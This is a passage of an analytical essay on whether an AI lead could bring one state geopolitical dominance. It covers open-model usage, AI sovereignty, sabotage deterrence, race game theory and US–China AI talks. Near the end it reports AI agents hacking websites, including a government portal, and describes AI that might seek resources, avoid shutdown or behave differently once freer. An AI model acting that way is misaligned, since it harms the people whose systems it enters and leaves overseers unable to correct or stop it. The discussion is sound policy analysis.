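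Chinese open models are now common worldwide, but estimates of their use measure different things. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Models from Chinese developers made up about 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, and models from American developers about 16 percent. *State of AI* (2025), by the model marketplace OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, measured the text that models processed for OpenRouter's customers. Chinese open models processed about 13 percent of it in an average week over the previous year and almost 30 percent in some weeks, up from about 1 percent in late 2024. By 2026, Chinese models held the top six places in one global usage ranking, Yicai Global reported.

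These figures probably overstate China's share of all AI use. Someone can download a model and never run it, and OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices. Most people use AI through an app such as ChatGPT, and neither source counts that use. Chinese models seem to do best among people who build their own products, while American companies still have far more ordinary users outside China.

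Open models do not make a country independent. It still needs chips to run them, and a downloaded model soon falls behind unless its developer publishes a better one. The Decoder reports that after the June shutdown, Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on companies to keep publishing their weights. An open model could also contain hidden flaws or political bias. But a government that keeps a good open model as a backup is less vulnerable to a sudden cutoff. It could still use AI, though it might lose half a year of progress.

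The leverage is weaker still because customers can switch AI models fairly easily. SWIFT is hard to leave because a bank needs a system that other banks also use, whereas a hospital can change its AI model on its own. In June, Fable's customers could go back to an older Claude model or use one of OpenAI's. American models therefore give Washington much less leverage than SWIFT does, unless customers build complex systems around a single supplier or no other model can do the work.

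### National programmes and hedging

Many governments now fund their own AI. In August 2025, South Korea chose five teams to build national models nearly as good as the world's best. Two months later, Nvidia agreed to supply the country's government and companies with more than 260,000 chips. South Korea may end up with models that no foreign government or company can switch off, but it will need American chips to improve them.

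European researchers disagree about whether Europe should try to build AI models that rival American ones. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", meaning joint investment like the programme that produced a European rival to Boeing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute replied that Europe could not compete with the United States in building models like Fable. He thinks it should secure access to such models through contracts tied to investment in data centres, and back those contracts with credible threats over trade. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said that Europe lacked large data centres and enough power, and that its best-known AI company, Mistral, had fallen far behind.

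Contracts would be cheaper than matching American laboratories, but they offer little protection if a government can override them on national security grounds. Röttger's plan therefore needs its trade threats, which work only if Europe has something the US government would hate to lose.

Businesses have so far shown less concern than politicians. In May 2026, a month before the shutdown, the French defence company Thales and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica signed cloud partnerships with Google. European firms still tend to put performance ahead of independence, according to analysts quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*.

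Relying on American AI can be sensible for an individual firm. Suppose an outage would cost the firm €5 million and it expects one every 20 years. Its average loss is €250,000 a year, so it should not pay more than that to avoid the risk. No single firm has a reason to pay extra to protect its government's position, but if many firms reason this way, the whole country becomes dependent, and its government may have to consider their losses in a dispute with Washington.

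Gulf states have tried to keep access to both American and Chinese technology. The Emirati company G42 removed Huawei equipment to win American trust, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The following year, the United States agreed to support a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American chips. But in September 2025, G42 and a university in the city released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on an open model from Alibaba. American pressure changed whose hardware the Emirates bought but did not stop them from using Chinese AI.

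### Choosing whom to depend on

If sovereignty over AI means being able to build all of it, only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China can qualify, and every other state has to depend on one or both of them. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) calls this the "N-2 problem".

According to an article in Just Security, states that depend on foreign technology can try to build everything themselves, accept dependence passively or spread the risk among trusted partners, and only the last option is workable for most of them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* similarly advises states with little room for manoeuvre to make it easier to change suppliers and to protect their most sensitive uses, rather than try to reproduce foreign technology.

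This advice still leaves room to bargain, because a customer with two possible suppliers can use each one's offer to bargain with the other. A country that could switch from American to Chinese AI without too much expense or disruption has some protection against pressure from either. Reiners notes that Washington has already relaxed controls on Nvidia's sales to China, partly because it feared losing customers to Huawei. The protection is weaker for advanced chips, because China can barely supply its own companies with them.

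Countries also depend on others that do not lead in AI models. Farrell and Newman argue in Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* that the United States is discovering what it is like when others use its economic dependence against it. China's control of rare earths is the clearest example. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* adds that the United States and other countries could come to depend on China in new ways as it becomes the main assembler of robots, autonomous vehicles and other physical products that use AI.

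The leader could dominate through dependence only if other countries found its AI both essential and impossible to replace. That could happen if one country had a far better AI than anyone else and kept it closed. A state whose economy relied on such a system might have to accept terms that no government would accept today to keep using Fable. There are now several capable suppliers, and open models are half a year behind, so the leader can impose delays and costs but would struggle to dictate another country's policies.

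### Whether the state controls the companies

The US government can use American AI as leverage only if the companies that own it obey. Anthropic disagreed with the Commerce Department's order in June but complied the same day. The Pentagon had more trouble getting Anthropic to provide something than the Commerce Department had getting it to stop doing something.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. LBC reports that the government responded by adding the company to a blacklist of suppliers it considered security risks. This was a severe penalty for a company whose model was reportedly part of the targeting system American forces used in Iran.

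The courts gave conflicting rulings because the government had acted under two different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

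The Pentagon, like Europeans who fear a kill switch, worries that someone else could alter or withdraw a model it depends on. The American government has more legal power over the companies that make these models than foreign governments do, but it still does not trust a supplier that can set limits on its own product.

The rulings were about whether the government could exclude Anthropic, not whether it could force the company to work on the Pentagon's terms. The government has stronger powers it could use, such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets it make companies give priority to defence orders. It can also buy from OpenAI or Google. Because three American companies have similar models, none of them can limit what the armed forces do by refusing to work with them. If one pulled far ahead, its refusal would matter much more, and it would partly control the country's lead.

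China's government has much tighter control over its companies. A 2017 law requires them to assist the intelligence services, and they must register chatbots with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. In November 2020, shortly after Jack Ma criticised financial regulators, officials halted what would have been a record share sale by his company, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. Anthropic, by contrast, sued the US government, won one of the cases, and in November 2026 completed the largest share sale on record.

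Beijing's control over Chinese AI companies does not automatically give it leverage abroad. Foreign governments are reluctant to rely on Chinese cloud services because they know a Chinese company can hardly refuse an order from Beijing. Open weights get around that distrust because users don't have to rely on the company after they download the model. Beijing could order developers to stop publishing weights and sell access instead. That would let it cut off foreign users, but it would also remove one of their best reasons for choosing Chinese AI.

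## How rivals respond, and whether the leader keeps control

A country that fears domination will probably try to prevent it while it still can. It may build up its own strength, find allies, steal the leader's technology or attack. An AI lead brings dominance only if all of these efforts fail and the leader's government keeps control of the AI.

### Whether other states combine against the strongest

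States have often joined forces against one that threatened to dominate them, as most of Europe eventually did against Napoleon. Scholars call this *balancing*. A state can balance by making alliances or by building up its own economy and armed forces. The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left a *unipolar* world, one with a single superpower, and scholars disagreed about how long other states would accept it.

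Christopher Layne argued in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) that periods of dominance by a single great power are short. Economies grow at different rates, so the leader's share of world power shrinks, and fear of the leader drives other states to catch up. His examples were France around 1660 and Britain around 1860, each of which faced new great powers about 50 years later. He expected American primacy to end between 2000 and 2010.

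William Wohlforth replied in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that a large enough lead discourages balancing. The United States was ahead in wealth, weapons and technology at once, so a challenger would have needed a huge coalition, and each member would have preferred to leave the effort to the others. Geography also discouraged balancing, because any country in Europe or Asia that armed itself heavily would have frightened its neighbours long before it could threaten the United States, an ocean away.

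Events in the decades since have supported Wohlforth more than Layne, at least on alliances. No military coalition formed against the United States, even after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which France, Germany and Russia opposed. But China's economy grew from about 11 percent of America's in 1999 to nearly two-thirds in 2024 at market exchange rates, and China used some of that wealth to build up its forces. Uneven growth, Layne's first mechanism, has reduced the American lead more than alliances have.

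American primacy also began unusually, because the main rival collapsed and nobody had to decide whether to stop the United States from pulling ahead. An AI leader would have to pull ahead of a nuclear-armed rival that could see this happening.

Wohlforth thought that an obvious lead also prevents wars, because no one misjudges who would win. An AI lead is much less obvious. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could go to war with each expecting to win. In September 2026 Trump said the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most measurements of the best models show a lead of about half a year.

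Countries might be able to balance against an AI leader without military force. If the allies that make America's chips and chipmaking machines came to fear American dominance more than they feared China, they could slow America down by selling it less. They have shown little sign of this so far, and they depend on American protection, so it would probably take a much larger American lead to change their minds.

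### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that can't keep up could try to hold the leader back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and knowing this should deter every state from trying. They think sabotage is easy enough that the United States and China already deter each other in this way.

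The sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival would start by spying on the project, then get hackers or insiders to spoil its training runs without revealing who was responsible. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' power supply or cooling, and as a last resort it could bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war. They also want data centres to be far from cities.

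The analogy between AI sabotage and nuclear deterrence is limited. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, while a state that relied on sabotage would have to strike first, against research that might look harmless. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a race for superintelligence could bring confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, with far less clear rules.

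One difficulty is detecting a rival's project, because satellite images can show a data centre and help estimate its power use, but can't show whether its chips are serving customers or improving the next model. Delay matters more as research gets faster. If AI made research ten times as fast, a project would make what is now two and a half years of progress in the three months a government took to discover it and decide to attack.

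States would also have to agree on a red line, the point at which sabotage becomes justified. "An aggressive bid for dominance" is too vague, since any large AI company could look like one to a nervous rival. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises this problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025). An article in AI Frontiers that defends the proposal treats fully autonomous AI research as the most plausible route to dominance, which would make it the natural place for the line. But AI is taking over research gradually, and an outsider could hardly tell when human researchers were no longer needed.

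The third difficulty is escalation, which the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raise in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A country whose data centres were attacked could retaliate against the attacker's data centres or other targets, and neither side could be sure where this would stop. An attacker that limited itself to hacking would run less risk but might not achieve much, because companies keep copies of their models and can restart a training run.

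Sabotage could still erase a leader's advantage without ending its project. If each successful attack delayed the leader by three months, two would let a rival six months behind catch up, as long as the rival's own work continued. The leader would presumably retaliate, so both might slow down and neither become dominant. According to AI Frontiers, Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage in AI at all. If they are right, states have less reason to attack each other.

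### The Manhattan Trap

People who want to race to superintelligence usually argue that whoever gets it first will be able to overpower everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument and ask how a rival that also believed it would react. If the rival expected to lose its nuclear deterrent, and with it its independence, the belief used to justify the race would also give it good reason to attack before the leader built superintelligence.

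The rival might launch cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories rather than start a nuclear war, gambling that the conflict would stay limited. Advocates of a race have given it some cause for alarm. Dario Amodei, for example, hoped that democracies could use AI to gain military superiority amounting to an "eternal 1991".

Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and they find fault with all of them:

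- **China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do.** But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no need to.
- **The project stays secret.** This is unlikely, because a project of this size needs a great deal of electricity, chips and staff.
- **China thinks it can win.** But then the race is very close, and the leader has no spare time to make its AI safe.

The United States gains little by going first if China can steal the research. But security good enough to prevent theft leaves attacking as China's main alternative.

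The argument is a good reply to anyone who is sure that superintelligence will be decisive and also expects the rival to do nothing. It has less force against someone who wants a good economy and a strong army but doesn't expect total victory, as Katzke and Futerman accept. The first of their three objections also overlooks that a government might race while its rival is unaware precisely because it expects the rival to become aware later. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security above all, so their argument doesn't cover a government that wants dominance for its own sake.

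They add that victory could ruin the winner's own political system. Whoever controlled an AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat domestic opponents, which would make a coup much easier. The country could then dominate the world while most of its citizens, and perhaps its elected government, had no say in how it used that power.

### How likely a preventive attack is

A preventive attack is one a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) note that researchers disagree dramatically about how likely such an attack is in a race for powerful AI. They place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end of the range, and Zachary Burdette of RAND and several co-authors, writing in 2025, at the low end.

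Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so many policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. Above all, both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over seemingly harmless computer research. Their source for this last point is a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

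The history of nuclear weapons programmes fits this view fairly well. American officials considered attacking China's programme in 1963 and 1964, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. The Soviet Union hinted at an attack in 1969, when China had a small arsenal, but didn't follow through. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, but none of the three countries attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons. So governments do launch preventive attacks, though apparently not when the target could destroy their cities.

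Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an AI race leading to war. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it had clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game probably overstates the danger, because its players didn't risk losing real cities. An AI race seems more likely to contribute to a war through a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, than through a sudden attack on data centres in Virginia.

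The doubts about preventive attack help the leader. If rivals won't attack, they have to rely on catching up, and a leader with self-improving AI might get too far ahead for that. But a government too sceptical about superintelligence to bomb data centres may also be too sceptical to spend heavily on building it.

### When both sides would hold back

Whether two countries must race depends on what each expects to gain. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models this as a simple game. Two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One will reach AGI first and receive A, and the other will receive B. If both go at the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c,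 which represents the extra risk of disaster.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. A country that goes at the normal pace while its rival accelerates then has an expected payoff of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 − c, or 58 − c. The table shows a country's expected payoff for each pair of choices.

| | Rival goes at normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country goes at normal pace | 70 | 58 − c |
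| Country accelerates | 82 − c | 70 − c |

If c is 5, each country does better by accelerating, whether its rival holds back (77 against 70) or accelerates (65 against 53). So both accelerate and get 65, although they would have got 70 if both had held back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side's best choice leads to a worse result for both.

If c is 20, accelerating against a cautious rival brings only 62, so both can hold back and neither has a reason to change. In general, cooperation can hold when

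(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting c, and here it is 0.2 × 60 = 12. But mutual acceleration also remains stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too. A country should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is greater than the left side divided by c. With these numbers, the threshold is 12/20, or 60 percent. If c were 40, it would be 30 percent.

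Quick copying makes cooperation easier. If a follower could soon get most of the benefits, so that B was 90, the gain from accelerating would fall from 12 to 2, and even a small risk of disaster would outweigh it. A government that expects AGI to bring permanent dominance will put A far above B, and is therefore much more likely to face a prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. If the countries value the benefits they get along the way, the threat of a race can keep both cautious. This works best while AGI looks distant, so cooperation may be hardest to sustain when AGI is near and cooperation matters most. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, starts from a game in which both countries end up sabotaging each other, and finds that repeating the game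 makes the rivalry worse. In Root's model, shared dangers such as misuse or AI that escapes control could still create conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. In their game, each country gets 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be more than one in two. The payoffs are only illustrative, and the conclusion depends heavily on them.

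They also give an example in which racing seems rational. The United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it refrains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it. It considers that outcome as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. An agreement that brought the Chinese risk below 10 percent would reverse the decision. Much therefore depends on whether each side could check that the other was complying.

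Katzke and Futerman expect this to be feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. That seems optimistic, since about 1 percent of China's chips could carry out a training run as large as those behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and the same chips can run shopping apps. Inspectors could probably find a huge dedicated project, but they might miss one that used ordinary data centres and better algorithms.

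### Reassurance and the talks of 2026

A leader could also try to make its rivals less afraid. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to destroy another state's independence, even if it could. They call this strategy *restraint*, and it would be in America's own interest because the aim is to avoid a war. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to be able to win a war.

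Promises of this kind are hard to believe. If a leading country became overwhelmingly powerful, it could break them without being punished. A future president might also want different things from the one who made the promise, or the same president might change once dominance was within reach. A public commitment that the United States would be embarrassed to break would therefore reassure few people in Beijing. Patell and Guest prefer measures that would make an attack difficult or impossible, but some of these depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

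A rival is easier to dissuade from war if it is unsure about the threat. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that AI can bring decisive superiority, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that it would then use it against China. Multiplying these gives a risk of 12.5 percent. If American restraint lowered the last figure to 20 percent, the total would fall to 5 percent, which might be low enough to make war look like the worse choice. Official promises of "global AI dominance" presumably raise the risk that Chinese leaders see.

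In late September 2026, Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The channel could be useful if American AI agents hacked into Chinese infrastructure, because Beijing might mistake the hack for a deliberate attack, a danger that the researcher Christopher LaRoche raises in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. OpenAI acknowledged that year that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. The September announcements did not define an "incident" or specify who would receive the reports.

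Neither Trump nor Xi agreed to slow down. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead should not open up its technology, CBS News reported. So the heads of American AI companies who had called for a slower pace that month got no international agreement to support it. Trump's answer matches the RAND game's prediction for a government that expects a large benefit from being first and sees little risk.

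The talks continued in November. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet.

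Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But Bessent added that the new agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI. It also seems easy to satisfy, since one officer could approve a long list of targets that AI had chosen.

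These agreements may prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a war. They do not limit how fast either country can develop AI, how many chips it can use or what it may do with a lead. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, The Straits Times reported. He also thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. If so, Trump might become less willing as China caught up.

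### Losing control of the AI

Even a country that won the race without a war might not end up in charge. An AI that could defeat other countries' armed forces would have to plan and act largely on its own. If it pursued goals its makers had not intended, they might be unable to stop it, and then no state would dominate.

Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they want, but they can't fully check why the AI behaves that way, so it may act differently once it has more freedom. It could also try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve almost any goal. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

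A race makes AI harder to control because rivals can catch up while the leader spends time on safety. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, since rivals could keep up with slow progress. Such fast improvement would also make control hardest, because methods that worked on one model might fail on a much stronger one a few weeks later.

There are serious doubts that the leader would lose control of its AI. AI may improve slowly enough for developers to find and correct its faults, and better AI could help them do it. An AI that breaks rules in tests is still far from being able to overpower a government. Some philosophers think a superintelligence would recognise what is right, though others reply that it might recognise this and not care. Rendall and colleagues call the likelihood of such an AI controversial and say that none of the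 scenarios is inevitable.

Even a very powerful superintelligence might do exactly what its government wanted, and then the other obstacles to dominance would matter more than the risk of losing control. But a government in a race would have to find out quickly whether its system would obey, because a six-month pause for testing could use up its whole lead.
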